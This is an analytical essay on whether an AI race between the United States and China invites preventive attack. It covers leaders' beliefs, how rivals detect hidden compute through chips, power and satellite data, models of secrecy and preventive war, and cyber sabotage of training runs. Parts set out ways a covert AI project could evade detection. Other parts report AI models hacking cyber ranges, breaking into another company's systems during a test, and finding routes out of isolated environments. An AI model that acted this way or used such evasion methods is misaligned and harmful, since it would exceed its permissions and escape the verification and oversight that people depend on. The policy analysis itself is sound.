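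Other countries would notice thousands of new satellites or a vast network of ocean sensors, and would have years to respond. They might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. The visible projects are therefore more likely to provoke a preventive attack, but a nervous government could also suspect a hidden breakthrough that hadn't happened.

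Some countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. Fearon notes that if missile submarines were no longer safe in the oceans, countries could keep them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, which seems fairly harmless. But countries could also hide nuclear weapons inside an adversary's territory, or program missiles so that nobody can recall them after launch. Giving junior officers the authority to fire would make retaliation more certain, but it would also increase the risk of an accident.

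None of this covers methods nobody has thought of yet, and Winter-Levy accepts that advanced AI might invent some. Fearon finds it hard to base policy on that possibility. If AI may be credited with any power consistent with physics, one can imagine endless threats and no defence, and the only rational response would be to destroy all such research everywhere, including one's own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Biological warfare became a real danger even though people once had no idea that viruses existed.

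The known routes to decisive advantage through AI look poor unless the lead is large and the rival is slow to respond. The chance of an unknown route isn't zero, but nobody can measure it, so a government's estimate will probably depend on how much it already fears the other side.

### What leaders might believe

In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what the technology does. RAND exercises give some idea of how such expectations might form. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended a course of action for the US president.

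The participants first saw intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and that it wanted direct government support. They had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company had in fact reached AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. To speed up American work, they often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

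Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Participants' views on this also influenced how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

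This is useful evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage changes what people advise. It doesn't measure how many would attack, since "countering" Chinese progress could mean export controls as easily as sabotage. Predd and colleagues also found that the aggressive responses would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, doing so might exclude the officials most likely to question whether the advantage existed.

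Attacks do occur in other exercises. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers explain that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, those states could see the leader's use of its AI as a threat to their existence. However, "regularly" is too vague to give a rate, and players don't face the consequences of a real war. The game shows that people who accept its premises can persuade themselves to attack, but real leaders would first have to accept those premises.

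Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would believe AI could bring decisive advantage. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that appears harmless. Winter-Levy similarly argues that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but have only a vague idea of life after another country has won the AI race, and that life might not be so bad.

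But Rendall and colleagues also think that leaders might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The two predictions are compatible, because leaders who have long ignored a danger can quickly become convinced of it.

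The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect analogy because American leaders had photographs of the missile sites and understood what the missiles could do, whereas no photograph can show what an AI will be capable of in six months. And although President Kennedy's advisers debated an air strike, he chose a naval blockade and then negotiated. A government willing to run nuclear risks over AI might likewise prefer threats to a strike, since threats leave the other side a chance to back down.

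Leaders may also come to believe that AI could bring decisive advantage too late to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring decisive military power only if it improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. A sudden leap would leave doubtful leaders little time to change their minds. The danger may be greatest when leaders expect a sudden leap and think they have just enough warning to stop it.

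#### What Chinese leaders appear to think

According to Rendall and colleagues, the Chinese government doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats to get policies that suited them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also finds a lot of hype about military AI, especially in the industry.

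Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and make better use of it. China would then prioritize espionage, and an attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

These are outsiders' inferences, largely from public behaviour, and a government with a secret programme would try to behave the same way. Opinion may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese strategists also don't need to be interested in superintelligence to care about their deterrent. Katzke and Futerman note that they already emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. If Chinese leaders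 came to believe that an American AI would end American vulnerability, their existing doctrine would give them reason for alarm.

That alarm could do damage without leading to an attack. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the related risk that beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how readily countries put AI into their nuclear systems.

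### Whether racing invites attack

Americans who favour a race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would neutralise nuclear deterrents, China or Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it. The attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using only cyberattacks, conventional weapons or a few tactical nuclear weapons.

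Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. First, China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but they say the United States would then have no reason to race. Second, the United States might hide its project, but they doubt it could conceal the energy use, construction and supply chains. Third, China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

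They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other. In their illustrative game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to think the chance was at least even.

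Their argument establishes a motive for attack, but a government can believe in AI strongly enough to race but not to go to war, because racing requires a much smaller sacrifice. In the earlier illustration, where the feared loss was 100, attacking was worthwhile if the other side had more than a 30% chance of being close to decisive success. Suppose racing itself means a loss of 2 on the same scale and would halve the chance of the feared loss. Racing is then worthwhile if the other side's chance is above 4%. Two governments that each put the chance at 15% would race each other and not attack.

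The other government's estimate might not stay at 15%. It will rise if one project keeps succeeding, and may eventually pass 30%. Racing would therefore be safest at the beginning, when the projects had achieved little, and Katzke and Futerman's warning would become more accurate as the projects came closer to success.

Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments are rational and well informed. If American leaders instead expected superintelligence to bring dominance while Chinese leaders expected a useful commercial technology, China would have no reason to attack. The United States could still have a reason to race, because it might want dominance for its own sake or expect China to change its mind later. But this difference in beliefs would be hard to maintain, because a government that spends heavily on a race has to explain why, and foreigners can hear the explanation. President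 Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

The opposite disagreement could lead to an attack without any race. A company's own government might see its AI as a commercial product, while a foreign government expects the product to end its nuclear deterrent. The company's government would see no need to reassure anyone. An attack would then look like unprovoked aggression, and the demand for retaliation would be strong.

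The rival also knows better than the leader how vulnerable its own deterrent is, because it knows where its submarines are and which of its trucks are decoys. It might therefore ignore a breakthrough that the leader considers decisive. If it has just found a serious flaw in its command network, it might panic over a project that the leader considers harmless.

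## What a rival can learn about a secret or private project

Foreign intelligence services can usually find a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and a leading AI project needs several. They have a much harder time learning what the software inside can do or what its owners intend. A government deciding whether to attack mostly needs to know those capabilities and intentions, and has to infer them from the buildings and their electricity use.

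### Chips, buildings and electricity

Only a few firms can make the specialised chips that train advanced AI, so an outsider can estimate how many exist and trace many of them to their buyers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster.

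Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Satellite images help locate data centres, mainly because they show the cooling equipment. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. One image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

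Private researchers can already produce something close to a target list. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, gives the addresses, computing capacity and operating status of 207 Chinese AI data centres, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with social media posts and the records of firms that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips.

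Electricity use is harder to disguise than a building, but it is also harder for foreigners to see. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an American authority with data from the national grid could find a hidden group of just 16 chips. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. In the 2010s, the Canadian utility BC Hydro used a similar method against cannabis growers who were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly that much. It cut the theft by over 80% by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power it could account for.

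A rival would have to hack the utilities to copy this method. If it succeeded, it might learn the project's size and also whether the computers were training a model or answering customers' questions, because power use rises and falls differently in the two cases. Physical evidence can reveal little more about what the software is doing, and it would not show whether the model in training was a modest improvement or the start of an intelligence explosion.

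### People, intrusions and publications

A rival can also watch the researchers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a project would be hard to hide, partly because another superpower would track the movements of well-known researchers. If twenty specialists in automated AI research left their employers in the same month and stopped answering email, a competent intelligence service would notice. It would learn that something was starting and perhaps where, but not whether it was working.

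A spy on the staff or an intruder in the company's network could read internal test results and code. Such espionage is by far the most informative source, and Western companies are poorly protected against it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 report that found security at the leading laboratories "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". But stolen test results describe the current model, and the rival wants to know about the next one, which its makers can't predict reliably either. Files about a training run also wouldn't reveal what the host country's leaders would do with a decisive advantage, since those leaders may not have thought about it.

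Rivals used to be able to learn a lot from published research. In 2020 OpenAI described in detail the design, training method and data of its model GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published findings on how a model's abilities depend on computing power and data. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies resume publishing such research and disclose how far they have automated their own research.

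A rival can also infer that a secret project exists when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The same inference is weak for AI, because nearly all the leading companies now publish less and have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

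### Arnold's observability objection

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that governments would probably misjudge each other's AI progress. The paper criticizes MAIM, the theory that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage, but its argument applies to any attack that depends on good timing.

States can observe compute, chips and data centres most easily, but Arnold doubts that these track progress well. A new algorithm, model architecture or way of learning from less data could matter as much, and none of these would appear on a satellite image. Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. So intelligence services can miss an important advance,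 though DeepSeek had mostly caught up with work that others had already done, which is easier than getting far ahead of everyone.

A rival can overestimate or underestimate a project. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new architecture until it was too late to respond. Arnold expects progress to come in bursts, possibly too fast for spies to report it and governments to verify their reports. The work is also spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites.

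A spy who copies files to judge a project's progress looks much like one who copies them to catch up, and the victim has good reason to assume the latter. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. A rival that knows this will discount reassuring evidence, even when it is true.

Arnold and AI Frontiers disagree less than they seem to. Energy use and missing researchers can reveal that a large project exists, as AI Frontiers argues, but not how close it is to success, which is Arnold's concern. AI Frontiers is optimistic because it proposes that states verify that nobody is attempting superintelligence at all, and finding a project might be enough for that. But in December 2026 several companies are openly attempting it, so a rival already knows that such projects exist and would still have to learn how close they are to success.

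### How long a project could stay hidden

What a rival can learn depends on what the project is hiding, and nobody has a well-founded estimate of the timing in months or years. For a hidden building, size matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would mostly be detectable if its owner didn't try to hide it. They can't rule out that an owner who did try could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. They base the lower figure on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

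An ordinary-looking industrial building is probably the best place to hide a large AI data centre, because lorries and staff could come and go for maintenance without attracting attention. A mine would be harder to maintain, and the seabed harder still. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run on the seabed, but that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very hard to do there. A state that wanted its own power supply could use a naval reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carriers can generate more than that.

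Parshall considers a covert developer that wants to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size at which two proposed treaties would ban training, within two years. The developer would need about 20,000 H100 chips drawing 32 megawatts. If it hid that load behind an existing factory's electricity meter and raised the factory's consumption by no more than a fifth, it would have to choose from about fifty American sites, such as refineries and steel mills, which is few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

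The two-year figure comes from a limit on how long a training run is worthwhile. If hardware, algorithms and spending improve at a combined rate g a year, a run longer than 1/g years will lose to one that starts later with better methods. Parshall uses g = 0.49, which assumes that a treaty has slowed progress, and gets about two years. Today's growth in hardware and algorithms alone (1.37 times and 3 times a year) gives g = 1.41 and a limit of about eight and a half months. Without a treaty, a rival would have to find a hidden run within months to catch it in progress, and would have to do so without the grid data.

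A developer could also split the work among hundreds of small sites that exchange results over the internet. MIRI, a research institute that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* assumes that the treaty is in force and that countries worldwide are cooperating to find violators. Nuclear history gives less reason to expect detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clear clandestine weapons efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but the count would not include any effort that stayed hidden.

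A company can make a secret breakthrough in a data centre that everyone knows about, without any change visible from outside. How long the breakthrough stays secret depends on the company's staff and network security, and at American laboratories neither looks like a strong safeguard. A government can also restrict a model to selected organisations. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which Beijing copies Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a powerful model to chosen organisations so that they could fix their software. Foreigners might then hear rumours about the best Chinese models but have no way to test them.

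A state that discovers a secret project may have less and less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this point about a pause in AI development during which countries keep buying chips. A country that cheats can cross the same gap in capability faster if it has more compute. The number of chips is also growing outside a pause, so a delay in detection that was tolerable one year might be too long the next.

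### Why private ownership gives little protection

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why foreign governments might not leave an AI company alone just because it is a private business. Governments buy much of their military equipment from private contractors, and they can buy AI in the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies could also become more closely tied to the government later, so a rival that fears what an AI will be able to do in two years has to consider who will control it by then.

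A rival may also see ties between a private firm and a government that don't exist. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao (2025), which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and regarded private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". Chinese officials may have been generalising from their own country, where leading AI firms have close ties to the government and, as Arnold notes, must assist it at any time.

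The American government could explain that the company is acting alone, but this would work only if Beijing believed it and Washington knew enough to say anything useful. Players in the RAND exercise described earlier wanted the government to have a quick way to find out whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which suggests that they didn't think it already had one. A government in that position can promise not to misuse a system but can't say what the system does. If Washington denies a breakthrough that Beijing's spies have seen in the company's test results, Beijing will probably conclude that Washington is lying, when Washington may just know less than Beijing does.

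If a private company really is independent, its government has to obtain the company's system before using it against anyone, which takes time and might leave traces. A rival could wait for signs of a takeover. But it would be relying on its ability to notice them, and for some purposes, such as a cyberattack, the government might need only access to a copy.

### Attacking on suspicion

The models of preventive war described earlier treat a shift in power as something that just happens. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) point out that a state usually has to choose it, by paying for a weapon that will be ready only later. They show that once a model includes that choice, there is no war if everyone can see the investment, however large the shift would be, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing.

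Suppose a weapon costs 10 to build and is worth 30 to the state that gets it, and that the state loses another 40 if attacked. If the rival sees every attempt, building always ends in an attack and a total loss of 50, so the state doesn't build. If the rival notices an attempt only with probability q, building is worth 20 − 70q on average, which is positive when q is below about 29%. The state is then tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon once it is finished. The rival can do the same calculation, so finding no evidence of a programme doesn't reassure it much, and it may attack a state that has built nothing.

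Debs and Monteiro think this happened in Iraq. Their shorter piece, *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), argues that Washington believed an Iraqi nuclear weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, because it would make Saddam Hussein's regime safe from removal by force. Washington expected small losses from a war before then. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders also lost confidence that their intelligence services would warn them in time. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit UN inspectors, but their findings were ambiguous, and the United States wanted incontrovertible proof that he had disarmed. It invaded in March 2003 and discovered that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it because its conventional forces could do enormous damage.

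The political scientist David Lake argued that the Bush administration deluded itself about Iraq rather than responding rationally to poor information. In his view, it failed to find out what the war would cost and ignored evidence that the weapons programmes had ended. Debs and Monteiro admit that their theory can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. If Lake is right, more openness about AI projects would help less than Debs and Monteiro's model implies, because a government that has made up its mind will discount the evidence.

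The model's most hopeful result, that openness keeps the peace, may also fail for AI. In the model, openness works because a state that expects to be attacked can decide not to build. But AI companies build for profit, and their government may be unwilling to stop them or may not realise that it needs to. The rival would then see the power shift coming and face the commitment problem again.

#### A suspect that could open its doors

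A country suspected of building a bomb could prove it has none by letting inspectors in. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study why it might refuse. In their model, some regimes can tolerate inspections, while others would rather be attacked. Saddam, for instance, did not want his supporters, Iran or Israel to know that he was weak. The potential attacker doesn't know which kind of regime it faces. Both sides know how accurate the attacker's spies are.

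In the paper's example, the spies are right 80% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the regime is the kind that never opens. Such a regime builds the bomb 82% of the time, so even when the spies report that it hasn't, the attacker still puts the chance of a bomb at about 53%. When there is no bomb and the spies correctly report this, the attacker still strikes 37.5% of the time. Once the spies' errors are included, a closed regime without a bomb is attacked half the time.

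Better intelligence makes the attacker more cautious. Above a certain accuracy, the attacker never attacks after a clean report and sometimes holds back even after an alarm, because a regime that expects to be caught seldom builds, and a rare alarm may well be false. Both sides gain as a result, and the suspect might even benefit from leaking information about itself. *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) models a suspect that can jam the other side's intelligence. The suspect benefits from being able to jam, but the attacker becomes more aggressive the more it believes the suspect has this ability, and both may end up worse off.

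AI companies are in a similar position. Each has good reasons to hide its work from thieves and competitors, but the same precautions keep out a foreign government that only wants to know whether to worry. Allowing inspections would also reveal less than it does in the bomb model, in which an inspection gives a definite answer. Visitors to a data centre would see racks of chips they already knew about, but could not tell whether a dangerous model was running on them or stored elsewhere.

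### How secrecy changes the odds

Secrecy can make an attack either more or less likely. In a worked example, a rival regards 100 foreign states with equal suspicion. It thinks that 30 of them have an AI project close to decisive success and that 70 do not. It attacks a state if it puts the probability that the state has such a project above 0.30, the threshold from the earlier illustration.

Suppose that 30 of 100 states have real projects and the other 70 are innocent. Suppose also that when the states are open about their work, the rival's intelligence service raises an alarm about 80% of the real projects and 20% of the innocent states. That makes 24 correct alarms and 14 false ones, so after an alarm the rival's belief that a state has a real project is 24/38, or 0.63. Under secrecy, the service raises an alarm about only 50% of the real projects, but about 40% of the innocent states,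 because they can't explain what their data centres are for. That makes 15 correct alarms and 28 false ones, so the rival's belief after an alarm is 15/43, or 0.35.

Both figures are above 0.30, so the rival attacks after an alarm in either case. Secrecy cuts strikes on real projects from 80% to 50% but raises mistaken strikes from 20% to 40%. Total attacks rise from 38 to 43.

The outcome differs considerably depending on the rival's initial suspicion, known as its prior. The table gives the rival's belief after an alarm and after no alarm, then the shares of real projects and of innocent states that it attacks.

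| Prior | Open: belief after alarm / no alarm | Open: attacks on real / innocent | Secret: belief after alarm / no alarm | Secret: attacks on real / innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 / 0.03 | 80% / 20% | 0.12 / 0.08 | none |
| 30% | 0.63 / 0.10 | 80% / 20% | 0.35 / 0.26 | 50% / 40% |
| 40% | 0.73 / 0.14 | 80% / 20% | 0.45 / 0.36 | 100% / 100% |

With a 10% prior, only an alarm in the open regime is convincing enough to trigger an attack, so secrecy prevents all attacks, which in 100 cases would have hit 18 innocent states and 8 real projects. With a 40% prior, secrecy is disastrous because the rival attacks even when there is no alarm. It was already inclined to attack, and a secretive state can't produce evidence strong enough to change its mind.

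Secrecy therefore hides real projects, but it also makes it harder for an innocent state to prove that it has none. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the rival initially thought a project was. In the open regime, intelligence reports determine whether the rival attacks if that initial probability is between about 10% and 63%. Under secrecy, they do so only between about 26% and 34%, and outside that range the rival acts on its existing suspicions.

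The alarm rates are invented, and the example leaves out some things that could reverse its result. A rival that can't locate a project is less likely to destroy it. If secrecy lowered a strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold for attacking would rise from 0.30 to 0.375, and an alarm that left the rival's belief at 0.35 would no longer lead to an attack. But a state can rarely hide the fact that it is keeping a secret. A rival that began with a 10% suspicion and then found a guarded, unexplained data centre in a former steel mill would probably become more suspicious.

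## Cyberattacks on AI projects

A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI project would probably try cyberattacks before missile strikes. Cyberattacks can ruin weeks of work without killing anyone, and the government behind them can deny responsibility. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that training is hard to predict even without interference, so a victim may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. They expect some of these attacks to cause severe disruption "with minimal diplomatic fallout". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also places cyberattacks among the milder forms of sabotage, well short of destroying data centres.

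States already tolerate a lot of hostile activity on their networks. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. *Red Kraken*, the Washington think tank CSIS's account of a July 2026 war game, cites an assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. The United States did not respond with force. It might be less patient with an attack that made it lose the lead in AI, because states' tolerance of intrusions depends partly on how much harm they do.

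Under the earlier rule, b × s × L > C, an attack that will probably fail can still be worthwhile if its expected cost is low. With the earlier figures (a loss of 100, a 50% chance of preventing it and an expected cost of 15), a missile strike is worthwhile if b, the chance that the project is close to decisive success, is above 0.30. Suppose that a cyberattack has only a 10% chance of preventing the loss but an expected cost of 2. It is worthwhile if b is above 0.20, and better than a missile strike until b reaches 0.325. A government would therefore hack some projects that it wasn't suspicious enough to bomb, and more of its targets would turn out to be harmless.

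### What sabotage could do

A cyberattack could delay a project, damage its equipment, degrade the model in training, or make the researchers stop trusting their results. Loss of trust could set the project back more than the original damage, because a team that finds one altered result has to work out which others are wrong and may have to repeat work that the attackers didn't alter.

States seem to have been interested in this kind of sabotage for a long time. SecurityWeek reports that the security company SentinelOne uncovered Fast16, a malicious program used in a 2005 attack to tamper with high-precision calculations. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it targeted Iran. Its possible effects ranged from faulty research results to wrecked equipment, and more than twenty years passed before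 the public learned what it did. Paganini's *Fast16* quotes the researchers' report, which calls the attack a "harbinger" of sabotage against extremely expensive computing work of national importance. A large AI training run fits that description.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme covertly by damaging centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, concluded in 2010 that Stuxnet may have destroyed them.

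The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put Stuxnet's delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence of any effect was inconclusive. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its machines. She thought Iran might even have gained from the attack, since it learned to protect its plants better.

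Both accounts could be partly right, because output can grow and still be lower than it would have been. But the broken machines can't explain an 18-month delay by themselves. If Iran had permanently lost a ninth of its centrifuges, enrichment would have taken 12.5% longer, which would delay a 12-year programme by 18 months. The loss wasn't permanent, because Iran replaced the machines. The higher estimates therefore depend on less visible effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for the fault and running the plant cautiously afterwards.

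Officials told Sanger that the operation was also meant to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Israel held off at the time, and Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. The delay caused by Stuxnet may have contributed to both outcomes, but nobody can say how much.

### Why the damage might not last

An AI project can recover from some kinds of damage faster than an enrichment plant can, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. If they save one every day and notice an attack immediately, they lose about a day's training plus the time needed to secure the system. If an attacker corrupts the model for two months before anyone notices, the developers may lose two months' training. How long an attack stays hidden can therefore matter more than how much it destroys. For the software that supports American military transport, CSIS recommends backups that nobody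 can alter and practice in returning to an earlier version of a model. The same precautions would help an AI laboratory.

A finished model is even harder to eliminate. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and an attacker would have to find every copy its owner had stored. Even then, the researchers would know how they had built it. Damaged chips could take longer to replace than a deleted file, but widespread equipment failure is harder to disguise as an accident.

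Isolation from the internet makes a project harder to reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company does its frontier training without live internet access. Natanz was not connected to the internet either, but Stuxnet still reached it. An isolated data centre needs staff, spare parts and new software, all of which give attackers possible ways in.

The attacker may also never find out whether the attack worked. Unpredictable training gives the attacker cover, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a poor model resulted from sabotage or an ordinary mistake. UN inspectors visited Natanz, the site Stuxnet attacked, and published counts of its centrifuges, but no inspectors report on the progress of secret training runs. A government that needed to be sure might attack again or decide that only physical destruction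 would reassure it.

### How long a delay would have to be

A delay changes who finishes first only if it is longer than the victim's lead. If a project is six months ahead and loses three, it still finishes three months before its rival. To lose six months, a project with a year of work left would have to average two thirds of its normal speed until it finished. The victim could also retaliate in kind, and equal delays would leave the order unchanged.

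A shorter delay could still prevent a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, described earlier, a project with a six-month lead finishes while its follower is still three months short of the point where progress accelerates. If sabotage delays the leader by more than three months, the follower's progress will already be accelerating when the leader finishes. Whether that would protect the follower depends on how much damage a superintelligence could do in its first few weeks.

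There is no good measure of the lead a rival would have to overcome. As a rough guide, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026. This comparison does not directly measure secret projects, but a delay of a few weeks would be small compared with a gap of that size.

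A security scare can delay an AI project by a few weeks without any sabotage. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems during a test and an evaluation suggested that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. A suspected foreign intrusion might have a similar effect, although a government that thought it was in a race might tell the company to keep going.

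Short delays are most useful when the attacker has a deadline. In the CSIS war game, an AI agent playing Beijing during a Taiwan crisis disrupted American ports for three to five days to slow the American response while China acted. A rival in an AI race could gain from a similar delay only if it could use the time, such as by finishing its own model or negotiating a treaty.

### What AI can now do for an attacker

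AI has made skilled intrusion much easier in 2026. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt at the same range.

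*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none that its builders knew of. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break in was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

A real laboratory would be a harder target than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, but this matters less here, because a state using its own model or a stolen one could do the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the earlier of the two successful models solved 39% of hard challenges on real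 software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, "Elite".

These results are some evidence that a rival could get into a project's ordinary office network. They provide less evidence about whether it could reach an isolated training system, and almost none about whether it could do lasting damage there.

### Whether the leader's AI would close the window

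The leader can use its best model to find flaws in its own defences before anyone else does. OpenAI did this in October 2026, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new routes to the internet from systems that were supposed to be isolated. The leader would also test its defences against a stronger attacker than its rivals have. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says that newer models have beaten that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

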